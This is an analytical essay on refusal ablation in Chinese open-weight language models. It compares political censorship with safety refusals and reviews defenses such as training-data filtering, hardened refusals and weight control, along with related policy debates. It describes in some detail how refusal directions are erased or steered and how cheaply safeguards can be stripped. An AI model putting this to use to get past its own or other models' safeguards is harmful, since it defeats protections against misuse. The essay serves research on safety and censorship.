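GLM-4-9B was the only one of the four models that refused anything, so a count of refusals would have ranked it as the most censored. It was also by far the most accurate. Refusal ablation would have had no refusals to remove from the other three.

Each model's 32 responses seem to come from only 16 prompts, each answered once before and once after an edit that wasn't supposed to affect politics. All 16 prompts were accusatory or provocative, so the results don't show how the models answer a neutral question in Chinese. The matched prompts about other countries, which drew neutral answers from every model, were apparently in English, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of subject.

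A second reviewer coded the same responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two reviewers' agreement was 0.79 on propaganda but only 0.40 on evasion. The gap between 94% and zero is too large for disagreements about labels to explain, but Phi's 59% is much less certain.

### Is framing replacing refusal?

Frank also argues that newer Qwen models have replaced refusal with official framing. Google's Gemini scored the answers, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official talking points).

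| Model | Released | Refusals in Chinese | Average framing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from four in 16 (25%) to zero between the last two generations, but they had risen in the generation before. A drop of that size could arise by chance about one time in ten. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock replies that Gemini flagged as similar to refusals.

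The framing score was already high in 2024, and nobody has checked the perfect 5.00 against human labels. The same judge also overcounted evasion in the ablation tests. Its scores rank the four human-reviewed models in the same order as the human labels, so it can probably distinguish Qwen from GLM, but the difference between 4.83 and 5.00 is too small to trust.

Other evidence also complicates the trend. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* reported in June 2024 that, in Chinese, the model was already giving official answers instead of refusing. Casademunt and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3.5 model refused 19% of their questions, while the older Qwen3-32B refused about 7%. The older model's rate looks low because they chose questions that it tended to answer falsely rather than refuse. Still, refusal has not disappeared from the whole Qwen3.5 generation.

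A much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), supports the general direction of Frank's claim. Across four generations of Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing rose. The study collected 21,708 responses from nine open-weight models that accept images. Two AI judges labeled refusal and official framing separately, and their labels matched the majority view of three human experts 89% of the time on a sample of 200 responses.

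Prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, which would raise a rate of 10% to 25%. Framing was most common, at 36.5%, when Yang and colleagues asked models to introduce a sensitive subject by name, without a picture. That rate is far below the 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, but it includes English prompts and two Western models, and the prompts weren't provocative. The Qwen generations also differ in size and, in one case, in design, so the change between them may not come entirely from how Alibaba trains its models to handle politics.

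These trends come from new models, not edited ones. They show that refusals can become rare while official framing stays common, but whether ablation has the same effect has to be tested separately.

### When a model skips its reasoning

Another sign of censorship is the empty reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produces on censored prompts. Cyberey and Evans measured how often this happens in three Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. They used 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on subjects sensitive in China.

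| Model size | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 7 billion | Sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 32 billion | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 32 billion | Sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

On harmless prompts, the models skipped their reasoning at most 3% of the time.

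The models gave no reasoning in 95% to 99% of their refusals on sensitive prompts, compared with 10% to 19% of their refusals on harmful ones (the last column divided by the number of refusals). Before declining a harmful request, they usually wrote about guidelines and possible misuse. This is some of the best behavioral evidence that political and safety refusals arise through different processes, at least in this family of models.

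In 44% to 59% of the cases where a model skipped its reasoning on a sensitive prompt, the response contained no refusal phrase. Many of these responses were official statements. Every prompt about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, drew a refusal without reasoning, while 95% of those about Taiwan's sovereignty drew an answer without reasoning. If this pattern holds in other models, removing refusals should help more with questions about history than with questions about Taiwan. Ko found much the same in the edited Qwen.

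Cyberey and Evans then looked for a direction that controls the skipping. They gave each prompt a score:

score = probability of ending the reasoning at once − probability of starting it

They weighted the activations by these scores, then took the difference between those from prompts that make the model skip its reasoning and those from prompts that don't. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model along this direction made it more likely to skip its reasoning, and steering it the opposite way made it reason.

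Cyberey and Evans's examples show that restoring the model's reasoning can bring out censored information. Asked about June 4, 1989, the steered model described the protests and the government's use of force. But it also wrote that the protests began that day, although they had begun in April, and it mentioned rubber bullets, although soldiers had fired live ammunition. In another example, it argued for Taiwan's independence after claiming in its reasoning that Taiwan won international recognition in 1971. In fact, Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the United Nations that year. Cyberey and Evans don't count how often such errors occur. In a third example, moderate steering restored the reasoning, but the model still declined to answer.

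Skipped reasoning may be more a marker of censorship than its cause. Rager and colleagues studied a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found that 96% of its refusals came with skipped reasoning. When they made it skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. They also report that skipping multiplied the gap between the model's scores for the words "Sorry" and "Okay" by 3.4, and conclude that it encourages refusal. That conclusion holds only if "Sorry" started with the higher score. For requests the model almost always answers, "Sorry" could easily have started with the lower one, and a wider gap would then make refusal less likely.

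None of this shows whether a vector learned from harmful requests works on political ones. Cyberey and Evans learned such a vector in eight ordinary chat models, and it cut refusals of harmful requests to below 10% in most of them, but they report testing it only on harmful and harmless requests. They found the vector for skipped reasoning in a different model, using prompts that included political ones, and they don't compare the two vectors.

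Casademunt and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested versions of two Qwen3 models that community developers had edited to erase a refusal direction. The researchers say this direction was derived from harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals of censored questions fell from 6.4% to 0.8% in one model and from 17.6% to 0.6% in the other. Erasing a direction learned from harmful requests can therefore reduce political refusals too, at least in Qwen3. The developers had also trained both models a little further to repair damage from the edit, so the edit may not account for the whole drop.

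### How much there is to recover

An uncensored answer is only useful if the model knows the facts. To measure how much censored models know, Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects and matched them with over 1,500 facts. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

Qwen3-32B recovered 69% of the facts without any intervention. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that also accepts images, recovered only 26%, but this rose to 73% after the researchers trained it on examples of general honesty. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the additional facts. Prompting alone raised recovery in larger models, from 26% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 40% to 81% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that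 supplied the facts, recovered 98%.

The models could also recognize many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its earlier responses as if another model had written them, it classified them as truthful or untruthful with 86% accuracy, averaged across the two categories. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92%. Qwen should have scored much lower if it simply didn't know the facts.

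These results probably overstate how much information is available on less famous subjects. A fact entered the test only if GPT-4.1 mini mentioned it in at least three of 20 answers, which favors widely repeated facts. The count also pools ten answers, while someone who asks once sees only one and may not know whether to trust it.

An automated search by Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refuses a wide range of subjects sensitive in China, including protests, human rights and the pandemic. Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model it is based on, discusses them. Much of Llama's knowledge of these subjects probably survived DeepSeek's further training. But the search only lists subjects that a model refuses, so it would miss any on which the model always gives the official account.

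This model may also have been easier to uncensor than the original R1. It produced falsehoods much less often than R1, possibly because it was built from an uncensored Llama, so Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their main tests. How much there is to recover therefore depends on both the model a company started from and how it was censored.

In some cases the distortion may be in what the model has learned about the world. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses "censorship bias" for the bias a model picks up from text that has already been through state censorship. Such a model may be less likely to express prohibited views even if nobody trained it to avoid them.

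Ko found that Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, gave "yes" a probability of 91% when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China in the simplified characters that mainland China uses. The probability was 6% when the prompt had the same words in the traditional characters that Taiwan uses. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, simplified text about Taiwan used the Chinese government's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional text did.

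The model may have learned the association from web text or from material generated by Chinese companies' models, which NVIDIA also used to train it. The model answers the question rather than refusing it, and erasing its refusal direction barely changed its overall score on Taiwan and 1989.

### What ablation does to the answers

The two edited Qwen3 models show how much the effect of ablation on answers can vary. Casademunt and colleagues compared each with its original.

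| | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, edited | Qwen3-VL-8B, original | Qwen3-VL-8B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6.4% | 0.8% | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Responses with a falsehood | 36.6% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 57.8% |
| Facts mentioned per response | 44.9% | 61.2% | 14.1% | 24.5% |
| Facts recovered over ten responses | 68.8% | 85.7% | 26.5% | 42.5% |

Both edited models mentioned more true facts than the originals. Falsehoods became less common in the larger model but more common in the smaller one, Qwen3-VL-8B.

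Ko measured the models' positions more directly, using pairs of statements. One statement in each pair agrees with the constitutional and governing reality of Taiwan or the documented record of 1989, and the other gives Beijing's position. The score for a pair is

score = probability of "yes" to the first − probability of "yes" to the second

so it ranges from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1. Subtracting the two probabilities matters because an edit can make a model more agreeable in general. This happened with Nemotron, which became more likely to say "yes" to both sides, while its average scores moved by at most 0.06.

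In Qwen, ablation raised the average score by 0.21 to 0.34, depending on the script or language, but the model still produced answers agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Adding a four-sentence system prompt raised the edited model's score to between 0.93 and 0.97. The official position was therefore a default that anyone running the model could easily override with an instruction, if they knew to try it.

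Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and most of the statements concern Taiwan's status, on which someone might reasonably decline to take either side. The three pairs of statements about 1989 are more clearly factual but too few to support a strong conclusion on their own. Both pairs of models were heavily compressed, and compression can bring back censorship that an edit seemed to have removed, as it did with Perplexity's model.

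### Does ablation remove more safety than censorship?

These results suggest that ablation should remove more of a model's safety training than of its censorship, if safety training works mainly by making the model refuse while censorship also shapes the answers it gives.

Suppose a model refuses a share r of censored questions, and a share f of its answers to the rest are state-aligned. The share of responses that are censored in either way is

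r + (1 − r)f

Suppose a model refuses a share r of questions and gives state-aligned answers to a share f of the rest, so that it censors r + (1 − r)f of them in total. If ablation ends the refusals and the new answers are state-aligned as often as the old ones, the censored share falls to f, an improvement of r(1 − f). A model that refuses 25% of the questions and gives state-aligned answers to 90% of the others would go from 92.5% censored to 90%. If none of its other answers were state-aligned, it would go from 25% to zero. For harmful requests, f is the share of answers that withhold the harmful content without refusing. After Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-3, only about 15% of its responses to harmful requests were free of harmful content, so f was small and ablation removed most of the protection.

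The results for Qwen3-VL-8B fit this simple account if we treat falsehoods as a rough stand-in for official framing. Assuming the published percentages include refusals in the total, 55% of its answers contained a falsehood before the edit and 58% afterward. Ablation seems to have turned refusals into answers of about the same quality as the rest. Qwen3-32B doesn't fit, because the share of its answers containing a falsehood fell from 39% to 24%. The edited model was more truthful even on questions the original would have answered.

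The repair training could explain this, since Casademunt and colleagues found that even training on ordinary chat examples made a censored Qwen model more truthful. But the shift in Ko's Qwen is harder to explain that way because, according to its maker, the edit erased only a single direction and the original model rarely refused the yes-or-no questions used for scoring. The refusal direction may carry a broader signal that a subject is forbidden, which sometimes leads to a refusal and sometimes to an official answer. If so, weakening that direction would reduce both refusals and official answers.

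The asymmetry also depends on the model. GLM-4-9B accurately answered almost every question it didn't refuse in Chinese, so ablation could in principle remove nearly all of its censorship. The asymmetry applies to directions learned from harmful requests, not to every possible edit. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered their largest Qwen model against a political direction, a count that included both refusals and state-aligned answers fell greatly.

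The asymmetry seems likely to hold for models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely refuse in Chinese and mostly repeat the official account. It is doubtful as a general rule, because two of the three edited Qwen models refused less often and also gave better answers.

A direct test would give a model both harmful requests and censored questions, erase a direction learned from harmful requests, and then repeat the same prompts without any repair training. People would need to judge whether the answers to harmful requests are useful, and whether the political answers are false, evasive or missing essential facts. Counting falsehoods isn't enough, because an account of June 1989 that leaves out the killings may contain no false statement. The political questions should be in both Chinese and English, and some should be neutral. Ko and Casademunt and colleagues have done much of the political testing,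 but nobody seems to have published results for both kinds of prompt on the same model.

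## Protections that do not rest on refusal

Removing a model's refusals matters less if the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or if the people who would misuse it can't get the weights. Developers have worked on both, and some have also tried to make refusals harder to remove. But all of these measures also work on subjects that aren't dangerous, so a government could use them to stop a model from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

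### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents relevant to biological weapons. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of the documents without further review. In the main stage of training, the researchers removed all the rest, about 8% of the total. In the final stage, they either did the same, removing 9%, or had a small classifier read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, removing 5%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

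The researchers then tested the models on virology and laboratory methods, using harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. On the public multiple-choice test they started from, a model could score 46% without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version that didn't show the options together, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

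These models had no refusal training, so ablation would have had nothing to remove. Training them on the missing material is a more serious threat. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred. But the whole attempt took about 17 hours on two processors, and a well-funded group could train them much further.

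Filtered models can still use information that someone gives them, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find such a passage can also read it, so the model adds less than it seems to. They also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects. This prevented models from using the passages, but further training on ordinary text quickly undid its effect on what the models already knew. No defense they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

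Biology may also be a favorable case, since much of the danger lies in specialized facts that appear in relatively few documents. Other dangerous abilities come with general competence. According to a 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, a model that can reason like a PhD chemist will also understand explosives.

Hacking is similar because it draws on ordinary programming skill. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its open-weight model K3. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model getting better at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security-related text and exercises in the later stages of training, removed both, and kept the general programming tasks. It then compared this model with one trained without the cuts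 by testing both on exploiting real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved only 33.3%. The additional training had therefore raised the score by 57 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by about a sixth. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from better general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without damaging the model. The company also left K3's original training unchanged, so this experiment doesn't show what filtering from the beginning would achieve.

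Maier reports that Moonshot aimed to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot doesn't claim to have made the model harmless, and its standard loosens as closed models improve. Reducing one model's ability also does little if attackers can download another. By Moonshot's own figures, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

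### Making refusals harder to erase

Other researchers accept that the model will contain dangerous knowledge and try to protect its refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to refuse at greater length, discussing the subject and explaining why they decline. They aimed to spread the refusal signal through the response so that no single direction carries all of it.

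Standard ablation reduced refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary models, to under 14% in a small Qwen model. In the models trained to give longer refusals, the rate fell by no more than about nine points and stayed above 90%. This training lowered their MMLU scores only slightly, by about 0.5 to 1.3%. But ablation damaged them more than it did ordinary models, and none remained fully coherent afterward. That damage is partly an advantage in a safety measure, because anyone who ablates the model ends up with a worse one.

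*INSEP* (2026) describes a defense that makes the direction harder to find. On the earlier map, the averages for answered and refused requests were 5 steps apart. If training brought them almost together, subtracting one from the other would give an arrow that depended mostly on which requests happened to be in the sample. INSEP does roughly this by training the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction someone would estimate. The model must still distinguish them, or it couldn't refuse one and answer the other. The difference probably moves to a less obvious place, where a better method might find it.

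*INSEP* compares seven defenses under five kinds of attack on eight models. It reports that an earlier defense, which had survived the removal of one direction, fails against a more thorough edit. It also objects that Abu Shairah's defense has been tested only against attacks that use the same kind of estimate.

Gains can be small even against standard ablation. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusted later parts of the model to compensate. After ablation, the protected version of Llama-3-8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unprotected one. Gemma-2-9B gained 14.7 points but lost more general ability than Llama did. Its harmful outputs remained about as common as before, so the extra refusals did not make it much safer.

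Most of these defenses also require a new training run for every version of a model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes one that developers can add after training, which would make adoption easier. But developers still can't update a defense after publishing it with the weights, while anyone with a copy can keep trying new edits. A defense against ablation also may not stop someone from retraining the model.

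### Keeping control of the weights

A developer can keep control of a model by hosting it instead of publishing the weights. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says open models may be riskier than closed ones partly because developers lose that control.

Anthropic's tests support this to some extent. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques that didn't edit the weights got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks, but never worked against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic benefits commercially from this result. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of hosting the model from the effect of better training, since Zhipu could have released GLM-5.3 with stronger refusals.

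Staged release gives some people access before others. Anthropic used it for Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own. Through Project Glasswing, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind.

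Five months fits a broader estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, which put the gap between open and leading closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Hosting and staged release therefore give defenders a limited head start. This helps with software, where people can fix a known flaw if they act in time. It helps less in biology. In a statement of Anthropic's position, Amodei worries that capable models could help turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against them would take years.

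Once the weights are public, the remaining points of control are the websites that distribute modified models and the companies that sell access to them. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal duties should depend on what someone actually knows and controls. Slater's main example is a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. As first written, it would have covered volunteer projects with no user accounts, so legislators exempted those who distribute an operating system under terms that let others copy and change it.

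Slater doesn't discuss refusal ablation, but the principle extends to it fairly naturally. The original developer can't control what strangers do with the weights. Someone who removes the refusals knows what they have done, and a website's operators know at least that they host a model labeled "uncensored". A company that sells access to such a model knows what it is selling and can block customers, so it would have the strongest duties. Such rules could reduce casual misuse, but they wouldn't reach copies that people share privately or keep on servers in other countries.

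### Would the same measures protect censorship?

All this work could also help a government that wants its political restrictions to last. The argument goes as follows.

1. A method that hardens refusals works on whatever the model has learned to refuse, whatever the reason.
2. A training filter removes whatever subject its keywords and classifier cover, whether that is virology or the history of 1989.
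3. Rules for distributors can apply to any modified model, including one that someone has edited to discuss censored history.
4. Governments that demand political censorship can require companies to use these methods for it.
5. So better protection against misuse also makes better protection for censorship available.

The premise about refusals is very likely true, because Abu Shairah's method needs only a set of requests and long refusals, and the requests could be about Tiananmen. The tests used harmful requests, so it is unknown how well the method would preserve political refusals.

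A company that hardens its model's safety refusals might accidentally make political censorship harder to remove too, if the two kinds of refusal share part of their mechanism, as they seem to in some Qwen models. García-Ferrero and colleagues' selective steering might then stop working. People who want only uncensored history would lose more than people who want all refusals removed, because the latter could turn to one of the many unprotected models.

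Beijing also has a legitimate reason to want tamper-resistant models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a standards roadmap that shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. If the government asked for tamper resistance on those grounds, the result could also make political refusals harder to remove.

On the other hand, state influence over models doesn't depend on any of these methods. The Jamestown Foundation describes control that goes beyond censoring answers to "shaping the contours of permitted knowledge". One of its examples is a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built by retraining an Alibaba model. A China Media Project study found that the chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of the Ugandan government. Ablation was unlikely to remove this kind of influence anyway, so hardened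 refusals would add less to a censor's power than the argument implies.

A censor who relied on filtering training data would have to delete a lot of it. Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, so a model that doesn't know some of them is much less useful. But someone who asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989 may need only one sentence, and that sentence could survive in a biography, a history of Hong Kong or an article about sanctions. Removing every trace would also remove much of what the model knows about modern China, yet the Chinese standard requires models to answer questions about the country's history.

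A censor might only need to thin out one side of a story in the training text and add to the other, rather than remove every trace. Ko found that an American model gave Beijing's answer on Taiwan much more often in simplified characters, possibly because of the balance of its training text. O'Brien and colleagues tried something related, adding false biology documents to the training text, but it barely helped to suppress the real knowledge. Even so, a model that has learned a fact can still repeat the official version when asked, as the censored Qwen models do.

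Filtering is also less effective against history because history is so widely documented. A user can paste in an encyclopedia article about 1989, and a filtered model can work from it. This same gap weakens filters against weapons knowledge, and it makes them a poor tool for censorship, at least for famous events. Pasting in a source helps less with an obscure local protest that only a few pages describe, or for someone in China who can't reach those pages. The user also has to suspect that something is missing. Circuit breaking could in principle stop a model from using the article, although ordinary retraining might undo that.

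The last reply is that filtering can be open to inspection. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, so anyone can check whether it removes too much. A censor would find this awkward, since publishing a list of forbidden events would draw attention to them. Few companies are so open. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material but don't say precisely what they removed or how much. The Chinese standard's 31 categories of risk are also public, so a public policy isn't enough to tell safety from censorship. The details have to be public too, and this matters more for filtering than for refusal because a user who is refused at least learns that the subject is restricted.

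These replies work much better for a narrow filter on weapons knowledge than for hardened refusals. A censor who trains a model to firmly refuse to discuss 1989 doesn't have to delete what it knows, so it doesn't matter how much material there is or how widely others have documented it. Anyone worried about entrenching censorship therefore has reason to prefer narrow filters with published rules, although Moonshot's experiment suggests that they won't work for every danger.

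### What governments propose for modified models

The most recent major American statement is a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees. In its foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen warn that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report describes refusal rates falling from about 95% to between 3 and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400. The chairmen also point out that copies are very hard to trace, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products.

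The chairmen's recommendations mostly concern where models come from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they include an American open-weight program, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list what a product contains. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A record of origins could help trace modified models, but it wouldn't show that someone had removed the refusals unless it also listed changes.

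A rule based on origin fits this problem badly. An edited Llama model that helps with fraud would pass, while a Chinese model might fail even after an American company had removed its censorship and strengthened its safety training, as Microsoft did with R1. A bill advanced by Congress also divides models by country. It would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

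Companies disagree about whether to restrict open weights at all. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others urged the US government in July 2026 not to restrict them. Anthropic, which did not join the appeal, says it opposes a ban but wants required safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick replies that restrictions would push developers toward foreign tools, and notes that Anthropic has released no open models. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

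It is sensible to test open and closed models alike, but the same test would be less informative for an open model, because it would mostly measure refusals that can be removed. If removing them costs a few thousand dollars, testers should also examine the open model without refusals, since a determined attacker will use that version.

Neither the recommendations Smalley lists nor Anthropic's proposal would forbid removing a model's refusals or publishing the result. A law that did might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include free speech protections. Those protections would matter particularly for a model edited to discuss censored history.

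China may restrict its own open models before the United States does. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a three-level system in which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for the most advanced ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, it is entirely possible that the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests will eventually lead Beijing to tighten control, though it hasn't yet. A security review would give officials an opportunity to ask whether a model's political refusals survive editing.
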